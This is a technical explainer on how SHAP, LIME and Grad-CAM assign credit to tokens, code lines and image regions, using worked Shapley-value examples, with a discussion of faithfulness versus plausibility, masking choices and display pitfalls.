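# SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM: how they highlight words, code lines and image regions, and whether the highlights are faithful

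## What a highlight claims about a model

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining single outputs of machine-learning models. Each takes an input and the model's output for it, and marks the parts of the input that supposedly led to that output. All three appeared in 2016 and 2017. They are post-hoc methods, meaning that people apply them to a finished model without changing it.

What the user sees depends on the kind of input. If a classifier labels the short film review "superb, never dull" as positive, SHAP or LIME might colour "superb" and "never" green because they pushed the model towards that label, and "dull" red because it pushed the other way. For program code, the model is often a detector, which classifies code as defective or vulnerable. If it flags a function that copies text into a fixed-size buffer, the explanation might shade the line that does the copying. For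 photographs, the usual display is a heat map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows two heat maps for a picture of a dog and a cat. The map for the class "tiger cat" highlights the cat but not the dog, and the map for "boxer" does the reverse.

A highlight is a claim about the model, not about the review, code or photograph it marks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, and such claims can be false.

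### Scores, units and reference inputs

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM always explain a single number, the score. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability of the class the model chose, or that class's logit (the value before conversion to a probability). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the class stays fixed while the input varies. If the model called the full review "positive", the score remains the probability of "positive" even for altered copies that the model would call negative. For a model that writes text, the score can be the log-likelihood of one token, meaning a word or piece of a word (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026), and Selvaraju and colleagues used the log-probability of a whole image caption.

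An attribution is a number assigned to one unit of a single input, such as a word or token, a line of code, or an image region. It is meant to measure how much that unit contributed to the model's score. This requires knowing what the score would be without the unit, but most models have no way to mark a unit as absent. Methods that test absence directly therefore mask the unit, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a filler. The input with every unit masked is the reference input, and contributions are measured relative to its score.

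Some invented figures may help. Say the score is 0.95 for "superb, never dull" and 0.50 for the reference input. There is then 0.45 to share out, and SHAP might give +0.30 to "superb", +0.20 to "never" and −0.05 to "dull". The three numbers add up exactly to 0.45. This property, local accuracy, is one that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, made a requirement:

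f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the score, φ₁ to φ_M are the attributions of the M units, and φ₀ is the starting value. Lundberg and Lee define φ₀ as the model's average prediction when none of the units are known. In practice, the prediction for a reference input often replaces that average. The values in a Grad-CAM map do not add up to the score in this way, and LIME's are not guaranteed to.

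The choice of reference changes the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list all-zero inputs, population averages, random training examples and blurred images among the common choices. In the United States, for example, lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official guidance offers two example methods, comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. The same income can be low by one comparison and ordinary by the other. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

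Much of the literature calls the reference input a "baseline", a word that also means an established method against which researchers compare a new one. One section of *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses the word both ways. It sets out thirteen baseline methods, one of which computes gradients on a path from "a baseline" to the input. This report uses "reference input" for the first meaning and "baseline method" for the second.

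### Changing the input, or looking inside

*Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, divides attribution methods into two broad types, perturbation-based and gradient-based.

SHAP and LIME change the input and watch the score. They send many partly masked copies to the model, record the score of each, and compute the attributions from that record. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for code to sort a list. If the model writes something quite different once "sort" is gone, the word gets a high attribution. The two methods differ in what they do with the record. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a surrogate to it, a simple and usually linear model that imitates the complex one near this one input, and uses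 the surrogate's coefficients as attributions. SHAP averages the change that a unit makes when it joins different subsets of the other units. Neither needs to know anything about the model's interior, a property that Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and many others call model-agnostic. (Some faster variants of SHAP do look inside. *MASE* (2025) used one of them, Deep SHAP, and had to leave it out for the language model BERT, which that variant does not support.)

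Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image without altering it. It works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce feature maps. Each channel of a layer has one feature map, a grid of activations that roughly keeps the spatial layout of the picture. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to the activations in the last convolutional layer, which is how fast the score would rise if each activation rose a little. It then uses these gradients to weight the feature maps and adds them up.

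*Interpreto* notes that the two families are related, since a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimally small perturbation. But the effects of a tiny change and full removal can differ greatly. Sarpong and Commey describe saturation, where the score has levelled off and a feature can have a gradient near zero even though removing it would change the prediction a great deal. A gradient-based map and a masking-based map of the same photograph can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

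They also differ in how much computation they need. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses 1,000 masked copies per explanation for LIME and 500 model evaluations for a variant of SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their text experiments, and Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 for each method on small images of digits. On 2016 hardware, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a Google image classifier. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

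The methods also differ in how they treat evidence against the output. SHAP and LIME give signed numbers, so "dull" can appear in red. Grad-CAM sets all negative values in its map to zero, so a region that counted against "tiger cat" looks the same as one that did not matter. To show the regions that counted against an output, Selvaraju and colleagues compute a separate map with the sign of the gradients reversed.

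| Method | Unit | Access needed | Model runs per explanation | Negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Token or word; also image regions | Outputs only, except for variants such as Deep SHAP | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Shown |
| LIME | Word, line of code or image segment | Outputs only | About a thousand to tens of thousands | Shown, though image displays may leave it out |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a coarse grid (14 × 14 in some older networks), stretched over the image | Gradients and feature maps | One forward pass, part of one backward pass | Hidden |

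SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM became the usual baselines largely for practical reasons. SHAP and LIME work with any classifier that accepts altered inputs, including text and code classifiers, and both are available in widely used libraries. *MASE* compared its method against them because they were the two most popular perturbation methods. Grad-CAM takes little compute and requires no retraining or changes to the network.

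### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, while plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for keeping the two separate and for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so every method would fail a standard of perfect faithfulness.

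Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, to see whether people would notice. When the classifier answers "wolf", a map that highlights the snow is faithful, even though it looks wrong. An unfaithful map that highlights the animal's head is more harmful, because it looks right and hides a defect that the user would want to know about. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

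An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg say Lundberg and Lee's paper does so. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the output of a simple rule, which gave a sickness score of 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both together. They counted it in SHAP's favour that its numbers agreed with people's answers. The criticism seems only partly fair. The test was meant for people who understood the rule, so their answers did carry some information about the "model". But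 the rule doesn't specify how to divide credit between the two symptoms, so participants used their own sense of what is reasonable.

In a clearer case, Mihaila openly ranks methods, including LIME, SHAP and a version of Grad-CAM adapted to text, by how well their highlights match words that people marked. On a set of ungrammatical sentences, Grad-CAM reached an F1 score (a combined measure of marks missed and marks wrongly added) of 0.356, against 0.468 for Mihaila's new method, which had learned from the same sort of marked words on other tasks. Mihaila defends the choice by arguing that deleting words to test faithfulness produces inputs unlike those the model saw in training. That is a real problem, but agreement with human readers still isn't evidence about what the classifier used. The comparison also leaves out every sentence that the classifier got wrong.

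*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on classifiers in a controlled setting where they could rely on a shortcut, much as the wolf classifier relies on snow. The training objectives that most improved the plausibility of the maps differed from the one that most reduced reliance on the shortcut. This suggests that a plausible map is weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, even when developers train for plausibility.

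A highlight can be faithful to the model without marking the true object or the true bug. Selvaraju and colleagues test whether the hottest point of a map falls on the object that human annotators marked, and they test faithfulness separately. If a detector flags a faulty function because of a comment that reads "fix this later", a faithful explanation marks the comment, even though the bug is five lines below. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human-made answer keys in tests of faithfulness, because one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models that cite documents, since a cited document can support an answer that the model did not take from it.

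Stable highlights can also be unfaithful. LIME draws its masked copies at random, so two runs on the same review may highlight different words. If the two results contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But a method that always highlighted the first word of a review would give the same result every time, regardless of which words the model relied on.

### What "used" can mean

So far "what the model used" has passed as one idea. It covers several, and they can conflict. Suppose the review classifier gives these scores, again invented, for cut versions of "superb, never dull", which scored 0.95 in full:

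| Highlighted word | Score with the word deleted | Score with only that word kept |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| never | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If "used" means that the score falls when the word is removed, "never" is the better highlight, because without it the review reads "superb, dull". "Superb" is much the better highlight if "used" means that the word is enough to keep the score up. Researchers have built deletion tests on both meanings, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The example is also difficult for any method that gives one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, but "never" affects this review only through "dull".

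An exact definition of faithfulness therefore has to specify how the input is changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it predicts the effects of those interventions to within ξ and the model has learned in training to handle inputs altered in that way. Suppose the interventions are single-word deletions and the tolerance is 0.05. The earlier attributions, +0.30 for "superb" and +0.20 for "never", add up perfectly and predict drops of those sizes, but the actual drops are 0.15 and 0.40, so they fail the first condition. The second condition is stricter still. An ordinary review classifier has never trained on reviews with words missing, so by this definition no masking method could explain it faithfully.

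A highlight may also fail to show which parts of the input the model's internal computation used. If the review had said "superb and brilliant", and either word were enough for a high score, the network might process both words, yet deleting either one alone would not change the score. Grad-CAM may also misrepresent the computation, even though it reads activations directly. Selvaraju and colleagues describe its weights as a partial linearisation (a straight-line approximation) of the layers that follow, and that approximation can be poor.

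Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between these readings has to depend on the explanation's purpose. A developer who wonders whether the wolf classifier would still predict "wolf" without the snow is asking about the effect of removal. A doctor who wants to check that the marked patch of a scan is enough by itself to support the diagnosis is asking about sufficiency. A map that works well for the developer may mislead the doctor.

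## How SHAP finds the top tokens in a text

SHAP shares out a model's score using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earn together. What each player adds depends on who else is already there, so the rule gives each player the average of what they add over all the orders in which the group could assemble. SHAP treats the tokens of a text as the players and the model's score as the earnings.

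For a single token the calculation starts from the reference input, with every token masked. Uncover the tokens one at a time in some order, and note how far the score moves when the token in question appears. That movement is the token's marginal contribution for this order. Then do the same for every other order and take the average. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, write it in this way:

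φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σᵣ [v(Bᵣ ∪ {i}) − v(Bᵣ)]

Here M is the number of tokens and M! is the number of possible orders. Bᵣ is the set of tokens that come before token i in order r, and v(S) is the score when the model's input contains only the tokens in the set S.

Many orders put the same tokens before i, and so give the same contribution. Collecting them produces the form that most papers print, with N for the set of all tokens:

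φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange those tokens and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones that follow. (Readers who look up the theorem in the 2017 SHAP paper will find other weights there, which fail for the complete input because they call for the factorial of −1. The form above appears earlier in the same paper.)

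### The phrase "not good", worked through

Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores for positive sentiment:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "good" | 0.90 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "not good" | 0.15 |

Two words can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0.50 to 0.40, a contribution of −0.10, and "good" then moves it from 0.40 to 0.15, contributing −0.25. If "good" comes first, it contributes +0.40 and "not" then contributes −0.75. The averages over both orders are −0.425 for "not" and +0.075 for "good". They sum to −0.35, which is the change in score from 0.50 to 0.15.

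Simply deleting a word gives a different answer. Removing "good" from the full phrase raises the score from 0.15 to 0.40, so "good" gets an attribution of −0.25. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) calls this the leave-one-out or counterfactual attribution. By the same method, "not" gets −0.75, and the two attributions add up to −1.00, almost three times the actual difference.

SHAP and deletion give "good" opposite signs, though neither is wrong. Deletion measures the effect of "good" next to "not". SHAP averages that effect with the +0.40 that "good" adds when "not" is masked, even though the actual phrase contains "not". A faint positive mark on "good" therefore doesn't mean that the word raised the score of this phrase. The same thing happens with the sickness rule from Lundberg and Lee's user study. Removing either fever or cough raises the score from 2 to 5, yet each symptom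 has a Shapley value of +1, the average of +5 and −3.

Now add a word that never changes the score, whichever other words are visible. With "today" as that word, "not good today" has six orders:

| Order | "not" | "good" | "today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, today | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
| not, today, good | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
| today, not, good | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
| good, not, today | −0.75 | +0.40 | 0 |
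| good, today, not | −0.75 | +0.40 | 0 |
| today, good, not | −0.75 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Average | −0.425 | +0.075 | 0 |

SHAP gives "today" a value of exactly zero, and adding the word doesn't change the other two values. Game theorists call such a player a null player. Naudot and colleagues show that leave-one-out also gives a null player zero, so this property doesn't favor either method.

### Three properties and one solution

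The argument for Shapley values is based on a theorem. In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per unit, and they look for those with three properties.

The first property is local accuracy, which means that the words' contributions add up to the difference between the score for the full text and the score for the reference input. This holds for every order in which the words can be added, because each word's contribution is the change from the score before it was added. It therefore also holds for Shapley values, which average the contributions over all orders.

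Missingness requires that a unit absent from the original input receive zero credit. If a classifier has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the 9,998 that do not occur in "not good" get zero credit for that phrase's score. The word "today" gets zero for a different reason, because it is present in its phrase but has no effect on the score. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee review satisfy missingness, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

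Consistency means that if a unit contributes at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whichever other units are present, its attribution must not go down. Suppose a retrained classifier scores "good" at 0.95 and "not good" at 0.20, with the other scores unchanged. "Good" now contributes +0.45 when it comes first and −0.20 when it comes second. Both contributions are higher than before, and its Shapley value rises from 0.075 to 0.125.

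Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. They build on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, which also assumed symmetry, meaning that two players who contribute equally to every group must receive equal shares. Lundberg and Lee still list symmetry among their assumptions in their 2016 paper, but argue in their 2017 paper that it is redundant. Any additive method whose values differ from the Shapley values must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency somewhere.

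The theorem guarantees unique Shapley values only for a given function v, which depends on the chosen score and way of masking. If a developer changes either one, the new function has its own unique Shapley values. The three properties specify only how to divide a total once someone has decided how to score an incomplete text, so they don't address whether the values are faithful.

### Reducing the number of model calls

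An exact calculation needs the model's score for every subset of the tokens, and M tokens have 2^M subsets. That is 1,024 model calls for 10 tokens, about a million for 20 and over a billion for 30. A program that doesn't store the scores has to compute them again for every token, which Naudot and colleagues put at M × 2^M calls. SHAP's *Exact explainer* goes through all the subsets in an order that changes few tokens from one masked copy to the next. This reduces the computation, but it still grows exponentially with M.

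The oldest remedy is to sample the orders in which tokens are added. Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper describes this as averaging over a small random selection of all orders. For a text of M tokens, each order takes M + 1 model calls and gives a contribution for every token, so 100 orders of a 200-token review take about 20,000 calls. With any number of orders, the attributions still add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the reference input, because every order starts at the reference input and ends at the full text.

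The individual values are less reliable. In "not good", a single order gives "good" either +0.40 or −0.25, while the exact value is their average, +0.075. With ten random orders, the estimate for "good" has about a 17 per cent chance of being negative, which happens when "good" goes first in three or fewer of them. Also running each order in reverse reduces this noise, and for a two-word text, one order and its reverse give the exact values. Tokens whose effect depends strongly on their neighbours need the most samples.

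The number of orders needed depends on the model and the budget. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of language models that classify rows of financial data, used the shap library's Permutation explainer to limit calls to the language model. The study reports that its chosen setting needed a fifth of the model calls and kept the attributions faithful. Kernel SHAP, another common method, estimates the values by fitting a weighted regression to randomly masked copies of the text.

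For text, the shap library defaults to a different shortcut, the Partition explainer. It arranges the tokens in a tree by splitting the text into two stretches, each stretch into two shorter ones, and so on down to single tokens. According to SHAP's documentation, the explainer computes Shapley values recursively down this tree. It divides the score between the two halves of the text, treating each half as one player, then divides each half's credit between its own two parts. Each token's value is its average contribution over only the orders that keep every group together. If the tree joins "not" and "good", then "today" may come before or after the pair but not between the two words, which leaves four of the six orders. The values here match the ordinary Shapley values because "today" has no effect, but in general the two differ.

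According to the documentation, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, M, when the tree is balanced. At depth d the tree has 2^d groups, and the explainer has to measure each one with every combination of the neighbouring branches above it shown or masked. There are 2^d such combinations, so depth d takes 4^d measurements, which is roughly M² at the level of single tokens. A 64-token text then needs a few thousand model calls, while the full calculation would need about 18 quintillion.

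Even a quadratic number of model calls is too many for a long text, so users set a limit. When the explainer reaches the limit, it stops splitting groups of tokens. SHAP's example notebook *Partition explainer* says that credit then often stays on whole groups, and that this is reasonable for text because each group is a continuous stretch. But the display can mislead, because all tokens in an unsplit group receive the same score. A phrase may be evenly coloured only because the explainer reached the limit before splitting it.

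There is little documentation of the method. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, could find no paper that describes it and had to work out parts of it from the code. SHAP's documentation calls its output Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. But a contributor on GitHub argues that they are Winter values, which allow groups within groups, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels them "Binary Winter values". The contributor seems to be right, since the tree has many levels.

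Other shortcuts mask a token only together with its neighbours. Naudot and colleagues slide a fixed-width window along the text and compute Shapley values inside it while everything outside stays visible. A window of one token is leave-one-out, and a window as wide as the text gives the full Shapley value. Any width in between loses local accuracy and symmetry, though a null player still gets zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use L-SHAP, an existing method that masks a unit together with at most two others from the two positions on either side. For both methods, the number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the text.

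Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared L-SHAP with the Partition explainer on summaries and answers from three language models, using similar numbers of model calls. They deleted each method's highest-ranked tokens, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured how much this degraded the original output. Deleting L-SHAP's top tokens did more damage in all five combinations of model and dataset, though the margin was wide in one (14.7 against 10.7) and almost nothing in another (30.8 against 30.7). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because L-SHAP worked on sentences and phrases while the Partition explainer formed its own groups of tokens.

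### What to explain when the model writes text

SHAP requires a numeric output, such as a classifier's score. A language model that writes an answer returns text instead, and there are two main ways to get a number for SHAP to use.

One keeps the original answer fixed. For each masked copy of the prompt, the program doesn't let the model write anything new. It feeds in the original answer token by token and records how probable the model finds each next token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average of the log-probabilities:

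v(S) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x_S)

Here x_S is the prompt with only the tokens in S visible, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the ℓ tokens of the original answer. With a one-token answer this is the log-probability of a class, so classification is a special case. The Partition explainer explains each output token separately, which gives a table of attributions with one row per input token and one column per output token. Adding up a row gives that input token's attribution for the sum of the log-probabilities. The approach needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, because heavily masking the prompt can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens are missing from any short list of the most likely tokens.

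When a model returns only text, as many commercial models do, SHAP can score each masked prompt by how similar the model's new answer is to its original one. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) turns each answer into a TF-IDF vector, which counts the answer's words and gives more weight to rare ones, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This compares vocabulary rather than meaning, so replacing "doctor" with "physician" lowers the similarity, while adding a single "not" to a long answer barely changes it. Naudot and colleagues instead compare sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations from a small language model that are meant to capture meaning.

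The choice of score changes which words SHAP highlights. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to the prompt "Name the capital of France in one word". Without "in one word", it might write "The capital of France is Paris". The probability that the answer begins with "Paris" is then much lower, so with a log-probability score, SHAP gives "in one word" a large attribution. A similarity score based on meaning hardly changes, so the phrase gets almost none. Both attributions can be accurate, since one concerns the exact wording and the other the content.

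Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the effect on real models. They tested several scores, including the shap library's own substitute for models that return only text. By their reading of the code, this substitute uses a separate summarisation model to compute how probable the original answer would be as a summary of the regenerated answer. For Flan-T5-Large, a question-answering model, attributions from the substitute had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to those from the model's own log-probabilities, where 1 would mean identical proportions. For DistilBART, a summarisation model they explained with a LIME-like method, the similarity was about 0.61. That gap is large enough to change a list of top tokens.

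The researchers recommend log-probabilities where available, because the resulting rankings held up best across different measures of damage. But when they showed pairs of highlighted texts to 88 machine-learning practitioners, with L-SHAP 60 per cent said a text-similarity score explained the summary better, while 34 per cent chose log-probability. The researchers caution that the survey measured only perceptions.

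Regenerating answers causes a further problem, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Local accuracy holds only if each subset has one score. In the two-word case, the score for "good" enters the total twice, with a plus sign when "good" is added first and with a minus sign when "not" is added after it. If the model answers the same prompt twice and the answers score 0.84 and 0.90, the two entries no longer cancel and the total is off by 0.03. Naudot and colleagues restore exact addition by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it, which also reduces the number of calls. They note that this makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset makes the values more stable but does not guarantee that they add up. Scoring a fixed answer avoids the problem, since the model generates no new text.

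Despite the name, TokenSHAP's scores are not generally Shapley values. TokenSHAP takes the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain a token, subtracts the average over those that don't, and normalises the results. The difference equals the Shapley value when there are two tokens and all four subsets are used, but not when there are more tokens, because it weights every subset equally. Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value. For example, if a score rises by 0.60 only when three particular tokens are all present, each token's Shapley value is 0.20. The difference of averages is only 0.15 for each token, which leaves 0.15 of the total unassigned.

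Sampling moves TokenSHAP further from the Shapley value. At its lowest sampling setting, it uses only prompts with one token missing, so it ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out would. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that accuracy rose above that of the lowest setting once they sampled 40 per cent of all subsets, but for a 20-token prompt this requires generating over 400,000 answers.

The main test in the TokenSHAP paper inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they received low importance. The average gap in importance between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by the language model Llama 3, and 0.017 for values drawn at random. Random values should show no gap, so chance produced a gap about half the size of TokenSHAP's. The test's premise is also flawed because a stray word can change what a language model writes, and a faithful method would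 then have to highlight it.

### From values to a list of top tokens

Users usually see coloured text or a short list of tokens, not the full set of SHAP values. Several decisions made after the values are calculated affect what is displayed.

Language models often split words into several tokens, which have to be joined to make the display readable. Adding up the tokens' values preserves the total, but it can give a word a different value than masking the whole word would. Suppose the score for "negative" rises by 0.6 only when all of "unwatchable mess" is present, and the first word is split into "un" and "watchable". Each of the three tokens gets 0.2, so "unwatchable" ends up with 0.4 and "mess" with 0.2. If the program had masked whole words, each would have received 0.3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by dividing the text into sentences, phrases and words before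 they mask anything. They compute values for sentences first and split only the most important ones further.

The tokens can then be ranked by absolute or signed value. In "not good", the token "not" ranks first by absolute value, with a contribution of −0.425, but "good" ranks first by signed value, with +0.075. A list showing only the top positive contribution would therefore give "good" as the reason for a score of 0.15. This happens because the values explain the positive class, which the model rejected. If there are only two classes, explaining the negative one reverses every sign, so "not" ranks first with +0.425. A signed list is hard to read unless it is labeled with the class it explains.

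In the display that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2016, red bars show increases in the score and blue bars show decreases, starting from the value of the reference input. The width of each bar is the size of the attribution. Someone used to green for support and red for opposition will read the colours backwards. TokenSHAP also colours from blue to red, but it normalises the values first, so the strongest shade in a prompt may not mean a large effect.

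Someone then has to choose k, the number of tokens to show. Suppose a 200-word review scores 0.25 above the reference input, and its five largest attributions are all positive and add up to 0.40. The attributions of the other 195 words must then add up to −0.15, but a top-five list omits this negative evidence because it is spread over many small values. The top five can also account for little of the score, if it depends on a hundred words with small attributions. An extra bar for the sum of the remaining tokens would reveal both cases, although large positive and negative values can still cancel within that bar. The ranks may also be uncertain, since another run may swap the fifth and sixth tokens if sampling noise is larger than the difference between them.

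### When readers cannot read the labels

A plot can be hard to read even when every value behind it is correct. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined SHAP and LIME plots for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are all written from right to left. They identify three errors, which arise in Matplotlib, the general plotting library to which SHAP and LIME pass their labels and numbers. First, the letters appear in reverse order. Second, in the Arabic, Persian and Urdu plots, letters that should join appear separately and in the wrong shapes. Third, the layout still runs from left to right, so a horizontal bar plot, for example, has its labels on the left, which a right-to-left reader reaches last.

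To measure the damage, they trained simple classifiers for hateful or offensive posts in each language and took 200 words per language from the top-five attributions. They drew each word as a plot label, read the image back with text-recognition software, and calculated the share of characters that came out wrong. An error rate of 0 means the software recovered the word, and a rate near 1 means the label no longer conveys it. They also tested a common workaround, rearranging the letters before plotting, and repeated everything with Matplotlib 3.11.0, which was released in June 2026 with a new text system.

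| Language | Default, version 3.10.8 | Workaround, version 3.10.8 | Default, version 3.11.0 | Workaround, version 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Under the older version, the default labels were useless in all four languages. The workaround repaired three of them but not Urdu, because it substitutes special characters that the test's font for Nastaliq, the usual Urdu style, doesn't contain. The new version fixed most of the default labels but broke the workaround, because Matplotlib now reverses text that the programmer has already reversed. Matplotlib gives no error message, so an update can make readable plots unreadable without anyone noticing.

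Zia and Malik's own package draws the labels separately and had the same error rates under both versions, from 0.009 for Persian to 0.361 for Urdu. The Urdu rate reflects the recognition software more than the labels, since the software had an error rate of 0.374 even on their larger reference images. The package leaves the left-to-right layout as it is and turns labels into images that screen readers cannot read. No native speakers have yet tested whether it helps them understand an explanation. It also needs whole words, because a fragment of a word in Arabic script has no correct form of its own. If a model splits words into pieces, the pieces must be merged to make a readable label.

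## What it means to remove a word, and what Shapley values can show

Shapley values are unique only for a given way of scoring incomplete texts, so they depend on what the classifier receives in place of the hidden words. Lundberg and Lee use the term "simplified input mapping" for the rule that turns a list of visible words into an input for the classifier. Their three properties give no basis for choosing between such rules.

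### Five ways to hide "never"

There are at least five ways to hide the word "never" in the review "superb, never dull":

| Way of masking | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "superb, dull" |
| Mask token | "superb, dull" with a placeholder between the words |
| Neutral filler | "superb, the dull" |
| Marginal replacement | "superb, plot dull", "superb, Tuesday dull" and so on, with the scores averaged |
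| Conditional replacement | "superb, never dull", "superb, hardly dull" and so on, with the scores averaged |

Deleting the word leaves a short, contradictory review and moves "dull" one place to the left. In program code, deleting a line can also break the syntax. A mask token keeps the other words in place, but it marks a word as absent only if the model has learned to treat it that way. A filler word also keeps the length, but hardly any word is neutral in every sentence. Images pose the same problem. LIME, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, replaces a hidden image region with an average of the neighbouring pixels, which may change little if the region already looks much like its neighbours.

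Marginal replacement takes words from other reviews without regard to the words that remain. Conditional replacement uses only words that fit the rest of the text, weighted by how likely they are there. Deleting "never" lowers the invented score of this review from 0.95 to 0.55, so the word contributes 0.40 when it is added last. With conditional replacement, the average score might stay at 0.90, because most words that fit between "superb" and "dull" also negate "dull", and "never" would contribute only 0.05. Both figures are correct for the same classifier, but the first measures the effect of cutting the word, while the second measures what the word adds to what a reader could have guessed from the rest.

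### From SHAP's definition to its calculation

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, but they go on to approximate it. With S for the visible units, H for the hidden ones and z for a complete input, their derivation has four lines:

v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S]

= E over z_H given z_S of f(z)

≈ E over z_H of f(z)

≈ f(z_S, E[z_H])

The first line defines the score of an incomplete input as the model's average output over all complete inputs that share the visible values. The second line writes this as an average over the hidden values, weighted by their probability given the visible ones. The third line draws the hidden values without regard to the visible ones, which is correct if the units are independent. The last line replaces each hidden unit with its average value and runs the model once, which gives the same answer if the model is linear.

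Text breaks both assumptions. Words are not independent, since "San" makes "Francisco" far more likely, and their effects do not simply add up, as "not good" shows. Words also have no average value, so programs that run the model once per subset replace removed words with a mask token or a filler.

Lundberg and Lee call the two assumptions optional simplifications, but users of the software may not notice them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Kernel SHAP is defined conditionally, but its algorithm draws the hidden features without regard to the visible ones. The algorithm therefore estimates the marginal quantity.

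### Two features that always agree

A very small model shows what depends on this choice. It receives two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and each case is equally likely. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the incomplete inputs score as follows:

| Visible features | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
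| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when the second feature alone is visible. The marginal version then draws the first feature as if it were unrelated to the second, so the first feature is 0 half the time. The conditional version takes into account that the two features always agree, so if the second is 1, the first must also be 1.

In the marginal version, the first feature adds 0.5 in either order and the second adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first in the order adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

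The marginal values show which inputs the model's output responds to, while the conditional values measure how much an observer learns about the output from each feature. If a text classifier responded only to "Francisco", the conditional values would also give "San" some credit, because "Francisco" is likely when "San" appears.

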